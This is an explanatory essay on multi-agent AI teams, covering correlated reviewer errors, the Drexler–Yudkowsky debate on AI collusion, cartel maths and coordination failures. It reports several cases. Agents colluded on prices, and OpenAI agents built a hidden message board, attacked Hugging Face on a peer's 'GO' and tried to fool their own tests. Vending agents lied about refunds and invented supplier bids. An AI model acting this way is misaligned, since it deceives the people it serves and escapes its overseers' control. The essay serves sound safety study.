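As an internal check, a few persistent dissenters may therefore correct a team whose members have followed one another into a choice that most of them would reject alone. They are much less likely to correct a team whose members all prefer the bad option, because they must then overcome both the majority and the model's own tendency to choose it, which takes the larger number of dissenters.

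The simulations were much simpler than real teamwork. The agents saw a list of opinions without any reasons and could reply only by choosing one. Many of the questions had no correct answer, so "misaligned" here means contrary to the group's own preference, not necessarily to human values. Still, in July some of OpenAI's agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. A designer can easily reduce this pressure by having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the others'.

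### Facts that only one member knows

A dissenter with evidence ought to be more persuasive than one with only an opinion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted for one. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something that the others didn't, and together these private facts showed that the other option was better.

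Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. If four agents tossed coins, the better option would win a majority 31% of the time, so most of the discussion in those other groups did little good and some of it did harm. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the choice itself wasn't too difficult for the models.

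Human groups make the same mistake. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and they tend not to mention a fact that only they know, or not to press it once the others seem to agree. In the payments team, an auditor might be the only agent that has seen a bank statement showing a payment to the wrong account. If the other nine agents agree that the month looks fine, the auditor has to recognise that the statement matters more than their agreement, and the other nine have to believe the auditor.

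But a team is easy to deceive if it believes every claim that only one member makes. In a second test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes was faster. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have found the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

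Telling agents to be more sceptical would help in the test where a scout lies, but in the other test it would make them more likely to dismiss a colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that human institutions vary their trust with the situation. A court, for example, discounts testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome but protects a lone witness. A payments team could similarly require the auditor to attach the bank statement to its objection, so that the others can check the evidence without deciding how far to trust the auditor.

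Mythos 5's results suggest that more capable models may overcome much of this problem, but De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed the majority more closely. Both could be true if more capable models are better at weighing evidence when they have some but more inclined to copy others when they have none.

### How much independent judgement do several reviewers give?

A team can add reviewers in the hope that at least one will catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* reviewers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means that one reviewer's errors are no guide to another's and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers that would provide as much information:

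n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Researchers have applied this formula to AI judges in two studies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

| Judges | Source | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
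|---|---|---|---|
| Ten (five small models, each with two styles of instructions) | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine (from seven model families) | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |

As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The nine judges' majority verdict was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% predicted for judges with independent errors. The best single judge did about as well as the majority. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs also divided human readers, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

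Reviewers built from a single model tend to share more errors than reviewers built from different models. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds, so only chance events in training separated them. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 independent judges. Rewording the instructions didn't reliably help either. On one set of questions, judges with different styles of instructions shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

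Sharing a model doesn't always make judges' errors more similar, though. On the same set of questions, two judges running on one model with different instructions had slightly less correlated errors than judges running on different models. On a second set, judges that shared a model were clearly more alike. A shared model is therefore a reason to expect shared errors, but a designer would need to measure them.

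Agents with the same model and instructions can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming project at the same time, 18 independently named their first branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". If a payments team used 30 such agents as auditors, they would probably check the same things and miss the same forgery.

The effect on safety is easiest to see with two reviewers. Suppose that each misses 10% of forged invoices. If they err independently, both miss the same forgery 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both miss it 6% of the time:

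0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

The second reviewer is still useful, since it cuts missed forgeries by 40%, but the finance director might have been relying on a 90% cut.

A weaker reviewer can sometimes add more than a second leading model. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. If the director pairs the first reviewer with a small model that misses a third of all forgeries, and their errors have that correlation, both would miss about 4% of forgeries. That is better than the result with a second leading model, but the small model would probably also raise many more false alarms for someone to deal with.

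Having two AI agents review payments works only if either one can hold up a payment. If reviewers vote instead, the weaker ones can outvote the better ones. In one test, adding small models to a panel of leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, but the three leading models, which came from different companies, were more accurate without the small ones.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign, and supplementing AI reviewers with other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. For example, a program that compares each account number with the one the supplier registered will miss many kinds of fraud, but it will flag a mismatch however convincing the invoice looks.

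## Would agents with different goals check one another or join forces?

Several reviewers may miss the same forged invoice because they share a blind spot, but they may also let it through deliberately. If the auditor on the payments team can trade its silence for something it wants, it may collude with the payer. A designer might try to prevent this by giving the agents different goals, so that each gains by exposing the others. Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both longtime writers on advanced AI, disagree about whether this can work.

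### Drexler's case for rival systems

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler argues that people could use even superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) without trusting any one system. He proposes dividing a large task among systems with narrow jobs. Some compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. Humans choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find its faults. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to humans.

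All these systems might collude against the people using them. Drexler's answer is that collusion depends on conditions that a designer can change:

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Free between any two systems | Only through limited channels |
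| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Different for each |

An auditor that keeps no memory of earlier cases can't collect a reward next month for overlooking something today, and a payer that can't message the auditor can't offer it a reward. If any one of several critics can hold up a payment, a dishonest payer has to win over all of them. An agent that doesn't know who else will review a payment can't tell which agents it would need to keep quiet.

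Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that make collusion harder. Varied systems produce better proposals, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem separately gives more stable results. But many agent teams in 2026 consist of copies of one model that freely share files and messages. Drexler's argument is also strongest for systems that only answer questions. Agents on a payments team, by contrast, act repeatedly in a shared ledger, so they can see what the others have done and return favours.

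### Why capable agents might cooperate anyway

Yudkowsky objected in the comments when Drexler posted an earlier version of the argument on LessWrong, an online forum. He imagined 20 systems, all much more intelligent than their designer, that would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all informed on each other. The designer has tried to make informing look like the best choice. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect this to work, because every system has a reason to look for a way out that the designer missed.

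Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues in two of its points that AI systems with different goals are likely to join forces. Point 34 is that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligent systems, for instance because they can't reason reliably about the systems' code. Twenty such systems with different goals would therefore tend to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Point 35 is that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people think they are playing its members off against each other.

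Yudkowsky also sketched in his comment how the systems might cooperate. Each would predict how likely the others were to cooperate, and would do the same if the likelihood was high enough. For example, suppose an agent gets 10 points if a conspiracy succeeds, 4 if it refuses and reports the plot, and 0 if it joins but another agent reports it. With one partner, it should join if it thinks the partner is at least 40% likely to stay silent. With 19 partners who decide independently, it has to be about 95% sure of each one. If the 19 are copies that will all decide alike, it only has to be 40% sure that they will stay silent.

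Using many different systems makes a conspiracy much harder, as Drexler argues, but Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems could predict each other well enough to conspire anyway. Humans can make conspiracy harder still by rewarding informers, as competition authorities do when they offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. If the reward for reporting rises from 4 points to 9, an agent has to be 90% sure that a single partner won't report, or more than 99% sure of each of 19 partners. But rewards stop working when the conspirators expect to gain more than humans can offer, and Yudkowsky is worried about systems that could gain control of everything.

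Two agents with exactly opposed goals would have no reason to conspire. If the auditor gains a point for every error it finds and the payer loses one, any deal that helps one hurts the other equally. But if the finance director would shut both agents down after a scandal, both would want to avoid one, and they could agree that the payer will make one harmless mistake a month for the auditor to find. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide.

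Another participant in the discussion argued that AIs with unrelated goals have no more reason to side with each other than with humans, as long as humans have some power. The participant added that AIs that partly shared human aims might even form a coalition with humans. Yudkowsky answered that members of such a coalition must be able to predict one another, and that humans couldn't predict superintelligent systems well enough to join.

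### What each side has to assume

Drexler replied to Yudkowsky that rejecting a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about how clever agents behave. He claims only that some arrangements of systems can prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable, but it is less useful to a finance director who needs to know whether a particular team of agents is one of the safe arrangements.

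Drexler's case depends on designers being able to keep the systems separate by controlling what each one reads, what it remembers and which other systems it can reach. OpenAI's failure to keep its agents apart in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to limit communication. The failure provides little evidence about Drexler's other conditions, because those agents were mostly copies with similar problems.

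Copies pose a particular difficulty because, as Drexler accepts, they may support each other's deceptions without communicating. He suggests often treating several copies as one source of information. Designers could also deny copies a shared clock, which would make it harder for them to coordinate the timing of their actions, or rerun one copy many times from a saved state to see how it behaves under different circumstances.

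Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the agents care about something beyond their current task. A critic that cares only about judging one document accurately has nothing to gain from an alliance. But even a modest goal can be enough, since OpenAI's agents joined forces just to pass their own tests.

The agents must also be good at predicting each other to cooperate. Yudkowsky found it plausible that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to prevent a disaster when somebody built stronger systems a few months later. Drexler thinks the weaker systems could help prepare defences in advance, for example by planning attacks and countermeasures in simulated contests.

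Another drawback of having AIs watch each other is that a system that catches deception has to understand it and reason about how other minds work. Yudkowsky thinks it would be safer to build a system that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. An AI that audits other AIs can't work under that restriction, because it has to consider how they might try to deceive it.

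### When does a price cartel hold together?

Sellers competing for the same customers have directly conflicting goals, yet they sometimes form cartels. Suppose three AI agents sell the same drink, which costs each of them 10 to buy. Customers buy 30 drinks a round, will pay up to 16, and always choose the cheapest seller. If all three agents charge 16, they make a joint profit of 180 a round, or 60 each. If one agent drops its price to 15.99, it wins all the customers and makes almost 180 that round. The others then cut their price to 10, and nobody makes a profit from then on.

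Whether cheating pays depends on how much the agents value future profit. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on profit one round later, so that with δ = 0.9 a profit of 100 next round is worth 90 now. Staying in the cartel is worth

60 + 60δ + 60δ² + … = 60 / (1 − δ)

Cheating is worth about 180, once. The cartel is stable if 60 / (1 − δ) is at least 180, which means that δ must be at least two thirds. More generally, each of *n* equal sellers compares a share of 1/n in every round with the whole profit in a single round, so the condition is

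δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum weight is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. If the sellers don't discount future profit but the game may end after any round, δ is the chance that it continues. A cartel of *n* sellers can then last if they expect at least *n* more rounds, counting the current one.

Cheating is more profitable when the others are slow to respond. If they take *k* rounds, the cheater collects the whole profit *k* times, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

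| Number of sellers | Minimum weight if rivals respond after one round | Minimum weight if they respond after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.97 |

The formula supports several of Drexler's conditions. A cartel is harder to sustain when there are more sellers or when their actions are hidden. When a decision is made only once, δ is zero and no cartel is stable. This gives the payments team another reason to use a new auditor for each case and to keep each one from learning what earlier auditors did.

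But having many sellers may offer little protection when agents act quickly. Suppose they change their prices every day and value profit a year away at 90% of profit today. The weight on the next day's profit is then about 0.9997, enough in principle to sustain a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers. Under the formula, the sellers only need to see each other's prices and expect a price war if they cheat, so they don't have to communicate.

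A cartel that meets this condition can last, but it may never form. Charging 10 is also stable, since no seller gains by raising its price alone, so the sellers must somehow arrive at the high price together. If they all know which round is the last, each has a reason to cheat in that round, which weakens the case for cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first.

### Anthropic's pricing games

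Anthropic ran games like this with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margin and offered to coordinate which part of the market each would serve. By the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

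Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public board that listed them. Banning messages did little to prevent collusion while the agents could see each other's prices.

The agents colluded even though their goals were in direct competition. They wanted the same customers, but they all preferred high prices to a price war, and that common interest was enough. The agreement hurt customers, who had no say in it.

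Drexler could reply that the games had most of the features that make collusion easier: few sellers, repeated meetings and visible prices. Anthropic was also studying its own models, so the agents were probably more alike than rival companies' agents would be. The results therefore count against the simple idea that competition makes agents check each other, but they don't show that Drexler's full set of precautions would fail. A game with different models, hidden prices and new players in every round would be a better test.

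Similar agents don't always cooperate, either. Anthropic also had agents that could talk to each other play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone betrays. They all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. If copies tend to make the same choice, a group of them may hold together as a cartel or all betray each other at once, and it is hard to predict which.

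### Training agents to follow a coordinator

Training may weaken the division between agents even if a designer gives them different goals. Developers increasingly train models as subagents, which carry out work for a coordinating agent. A subagent earns its reward by completing the work it receives, so it may learn to accept assignments from other agents generally, including agents with no authority to give them.

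OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' unauthorised communication to such a source. In its past training runs, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the official tool for working together had communicated through other means. Typically, one agent left a file somewhere as a reminder to itself, others noticed it, and they realised they could use the same place to cooperate. The most serious forms of this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident.

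An agent could defer to another agent despite its own objections. One agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused because it recognised that its task didn't cover attacks on another company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In the payments team, an approver with good instructions might similarly release a suspicious payment because the coordinator sounded confident.

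OpenAI's explanation is plausible but uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't compared the model with an otherwise identical one that had no multi-agent training. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also cooperated across separate test runs, and Anderson thinks it probably had similar training, though nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this. If subagent training is the main cause, developers know what to change. Anderson would be more worried if the models had learned to seek help from other agents just because doing so helps them finish difficult tasks, since almost any demanding training could then teach the same habit.

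Cooperative training may also make collusion harder to detect. Agents that have to finish within a limited number of words and turns may develop a shorthand that people and monitoring systems struggle to read.

### Training agents to withstand rivals

The opposite approach is to train agents to defend their interests against others that might cheat them. The best-known evidence on the effects comes from Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. Futurism describes a version called the Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location. In the Arena, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors.

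Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and the later Anthropic models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this conduct to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company left that training out of Opus 4.8.

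Opus 4.8 behaved better but was much easier to defraud. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, it lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The lies and threats over supplies stopped when Anthropic removed the training. Anderson writes that the misconduct disappeared, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

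The simulation gave agents a tool for reporting one another's unfair behaviour, which should have served as a check. Before joining the cartel, the Opus 4.8 agent wondered whether someone might report it, then decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination. Another time, it turned down a deal because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. It seemed to hold back because it feared punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. A reporting tool can deter an agent that fears punishment only if the agent expects others to use it.

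This makes a trade-off between honesty and resistance to fraud plausible, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in more than the missing training. Opus 4.8 also reasoned at much greater length on its highest setting, which forced it to condense its memory more than twice as often. It did much better on a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7, so lost memory may explain some of its gullibility. The agents also often identified their setting as a simulation, which may have led them to treat deception as less serious.

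Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports similarly mixed results outside the vending business. The model was more honest than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent, but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed this gap in practice.

Better behaviour didn't last from one model to the next. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier, deceptive models. Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These results don't show whether the same kind of training was responsible.

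The vending agents treated each other as rivals or partners, depending on which paid better. Training an auditor to be tough and suspicious may make it harder to fool, but may also lead it to demand more in exchange for its silence.

### Teaching agents whom to distrust

After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with. It began building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes these as instructions that other agents send outside sanctioned channels. OpenAI is also training models to stay within their original task and permissions when they meet persuasive peers or find exposed passwords.

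This aim is narrower than making agents tough negotiators, so it may avoid some of the side effects seen in the vending business. An agent that learned this well would have ignored the "GO" on the message board, but it would still do useful work with other agents through the official tools.

However, the training protects people only if the instructions sent through official channels are acceptable. If the payments team's coordinator orders false due dates through the proper mailbox, an intake agent that trusts official messages will enter them. The agent also needs to know which requests exceed the coordinator's authority and have a way to check with the finance director.

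Warnings may also arrive through improvised channels. Suppose one agent discovers a fraud and can reach the auditor only by leaving a note in a shared folder. The auditor should refuse any orders in the note but still consider its information and look at the bank statement mentioned there.

Anderson sees a wider risk that agents trained to resist outside influence could become more attached to their current goals and harder for humans to correct. An AI grader that penalises bad behaviour isn't a complete solution, because if the behaviour still earns high rewards, models may learn to do it more subtly or collude to hide it from the grader.

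### Do rogue swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that swarms acting against their developers' wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and will therefore be more dangerous. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and look for help. As models improve, agents with ordinary goals will get stuck less often, so ambitious agents could make up a larger share of those looking for partners. Suppose 1,000 agents have ordinary goals and ten have very ambitious ones. If 2% of the ordinary agents and 90% of the ambitious ones get stuck, 20 ordinary and nine ambitious agents look for partners, so 31% of those looking are ambitious. If better models cut the ordinary agents' rate to 0.1% and the ambitious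 agents' rate stays the same, one ordinary agent and nine ambitious ones look for partners, and the ambitious share rises to 90%.

The July incident fits only part of this argument, because the agents that looked for help were stuck on impossible tasks rather than pursuing ambitious goals. As long as developers accidentally give agents broken tasks, modest agents will keep looking for help too. In the example, improvement makes swarms rarer as well as more ambitious, because the total number of agents seeking help falls from 29 to ten. Whether the overall danger rises depends on how much more harm an ambitious swarm would do.

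Agents in a swarm may occasionally drift toward new goals. An agent with an ambitious new goal has more reason to recruit others to it, so ambitious goals may spread further. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals would spread more readily than modest ones if agents promoted both equally hard.

OpenAI's account gives some evidence of drift. Some agents stopped reasoning about what would help their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Yet, as Anderson concedes, the swarm stayed focused on passing its cybersecurity test, so the agents' final goal did not change much even as their methods became far more ambitious.

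Anything that destroys some swarms and spares others will select for those that are persistent and hard to detect. For instance, agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased the first one. Anderson also expects accounts of the incident to enter the training data of future models. A single case would probably have little effect, but repeated incidents might gradually strengthen models' tendency to form swarms.

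This is a stronger reason to expect surviving swarms to be persistent and secretive than to expect them to be ambitious. A swarm can pursue a modest goal with great persistence, as OpenAI's agents did when they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. A very ambitious swarm might also attract attention sooner, because it needs more resources and recruits, and selection would then favor less ambitious swarms.

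Developers can influence selection through what they reward. If an agent scores higher by using answers from an unauthorised message board, training strengthens the habit whether or not anyone notices the board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that can stop without losing its reward has less reason to recruit others to help it cheat. Such rewards should prevent many swarms like the one in July, but they offer less protection against an agent that values an ambitious goal more than the reward for stopping.

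## How does disunity turn into conflict and breakdown?

Agents that don't collude against people can still do harm by getting in each other's way, even when they share a goal. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. After 12 hours, every swarm had produced a bad game. The games ran too fast or too slow for people, and their interfaces were very hard to understand.

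### Eighty agents and one codebase

Programmers who share a codebase usually propose each change as a "pull request", which somebody merges into the main version. If two requests change the same lines differently, one programmer has to rework theirs before it can be merged. Anthropic measured how many requests each swarm merged and how much agents contributed to each other's files.

| Model | Requests merged | Work on shared files |
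|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In the swarms of 80 agents, those running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and those running on Opus 4.6 opened 980. They closed few of these requests and often abandoned one when it conflicted with another. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by barely collaborating, with the typical agent writing nearly all of each file it worked on. A payments team could similarly prevent duplicate payments by giving each intake agent its own suppliers. But then no second agent would look at an invoice, so the team would lose a possible check.

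Giving the swarms a structure made little difference. Some swarms received a list of teams to form, and others had a chief executive whose assignments everyone else had to accept. In theory, agents with identical goals can coordinate if one of them simply announces what it will do, because none of them gains by lying. But Hammond and colleagues point out that the agents must first recognise when they need to coordinate and about what, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, shows that models can get better at this.

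Agents can also fail because they agree too readily. The AI Village is a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue goals together for eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the agents discussing tasks they might ask humans to carry out. One suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a launch across 24 time zones, while calling each other's ideas brilliant. The scavenger hunt failed because it had grown too large, though no agent had opposed another.

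### How identical choices jammed a queue

In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

Agents can each make a sensible choice and still all end up worse off. Suppose ten agents share a system that fills its job slots by picking requests at random. If each agent sends one request a second, each gets a tenth of the slots. An agent that sends 30 a second while the others send one gets about 77%. But if all ten send 30, each gets a tenth again, and the system has to sort through 300 requests a second instead of ten. If the sorting uses up capacity, every agent gets fewer jobs done.

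The agents failed because they acted alike without coordinating, so acting alike does not make a group united. A united group would have taken turns. Taking turns can be harder for copies than for other agents, because it requires them to do different things. If two copies collide and both decide to wait five seconds, they will collide again. They need something that makes them act at different times, such as a numbered place in the queue or a random waiting time.

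Similarity could also help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning that Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does might conclude that if it asks slowly, they will too. The agents in the queue don't seem to have reasoned this way.

Jams like this can also harm outsiders. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. If thousands of assistants did the same, restaurants would turn customers away and then have empty tables.

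### What goes wrong in failed teams?

Several groups of researchers have sorted the failures of agent teams into types. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 types of failure in three categories. The current version of their study covers 1,642 records of teams at work:

- System design accounts for about 44% of the failures. Agents ignored their task or role, repeated steps, or didn't know when to stop.
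- "Inter-agent misalignment" accounts for about 32%. Agents withheld information, ignored each other or failed to ask for clarification. None of this requires a misaligned goal.
- Verification accounts for about 24%. Agents stopped too early, or checked the work badly or not at all.

Only about a third of the failures are classed as agents dealing badly with each other. Even that category includes agents whose actions didn't match their own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. The teams also ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

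Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones to find out which errors matter. Counting errors alone would not have shown this, because about 91% of the successful debates also contained at least one.

| Problem | Successful debates with the problem | Failed debates with the problem |
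|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persisting with a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Poor coordination and premature agreement were both much more common in failed debates. Many of the failed teams needed more disagreement, or at least more attention to it. Teams whose members all ran on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more trouble recovering from errors. Part of the contrast in the last row is to be expected, because a team that keeps a wrong view of the problem is likely to reach a wrong answer.

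Giving the team better evidence reduced failures more than changing its structure. Pitre and colleagues found that on questions that required agents to combine several documents, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. The agents ran on freely available models, some very small, so stronger models might behave differently.

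A company can often avoid these problems by not using a team. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews comparisons in which simpler systems generally did better than teams with the same budget. The drawbacks of division are therefore a reason to use one agent, but they don't show that a more united team would be worth having.

When agents work for different people or companies, one agent can't simply replace them all. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents, tools and instructions. The tasks ranged from legal work to contract negotiations. The models included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failures aren't limited to old models.

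No agent in these runs checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent wrongly said it couldn't reach the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have used a script. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that such a false report could spread through a team and discourage everyone from trying again. Lead agents often submitted their work before others had replied, especially in large teams. Some reports described documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them.

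The two sides of a deal also sometimes filed conflicting records. If the buyer's and seller's agents record different delivery dates, neither company may notice until the goods are late. The agents' failure to coordinate then gives the companies grounds for a dispute.

### Why fight when a bargain would suit both sides?

Agents with opposed goals have something to fight over from the start. But fighting uses up time or resources on both sides, and they could avoid that loss by agreeing on roughly the result they expect from a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war anyway. His model applies to any two parties that can either divide something or fight over it.

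Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fight costs the two sides c_A and c_B. On average, A gets p − c_A from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c_B. If x is the share that A receives in a peaceful settlement, both sides prefer the settlement when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If A and its opponent are equally likely to win, and fighting destroys 0.1 of value for each, then any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. This range is 0.2 wide, which equals the total value the fight would destroy. As long as fighting destroys some value and neither side enjoys gambling, some peaceful split is better for both.

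If A believes its chance of winning is 0.75, while B still thinks the odds are equal, then A demands at least 0.65, B will concede at most 0.6, and no bargain is possible. In general, agreement is impossible when the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances exceeds 1 by more than their combined losses from fighting. Here the sum is 1.25, which exceeds 1 by 0.25, and the combined losses are only 0.2.

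Fights are therefore harder to avoid when they would do little damage to either side. If the damage to each side rose to 0.15, A would accept 0.60 and B would concede up to 0.65, so they could settle despite the same disagreement. An AI agent that fights over a server may risk only some computing time, which leaves little room for a bargain if either side is overconfident.

The two sides could compare what they know and correct their estimates, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If A asked for less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would make that claim true or not, and A would learn nothing from it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and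 revealing Japan's plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

Hammond and colleagues apply Fearon's causes of war to AI systems. They suggest that agents might establish trust in ways that states can't, such as by making themselves more transparent to each other, but most of the results are still theoretical. The agents that accepted each other's claims without checking had a different problem, because an agent that believes every bluff will avoid many fights by giving way, which harms the person it represents.

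### When neither side can trust a promise

Two sides may agree about the odds and still fight because they can't rely on each other to keep a deal, which is called a commitment problem. One version arises when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, whichever attacks first wins it all 65% of the time, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, so it won't keep a peace that gives it less. Two shares of 0.55 add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide, so any split gives at least one side a reason to attack.

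Both would still be better off with an equal split than with a fight at even odds, which would give each of them 0.4 on average. But they can't trust each other to keep to the split. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but they shrink the range of workable agreements, which makes other problems harder to solve.

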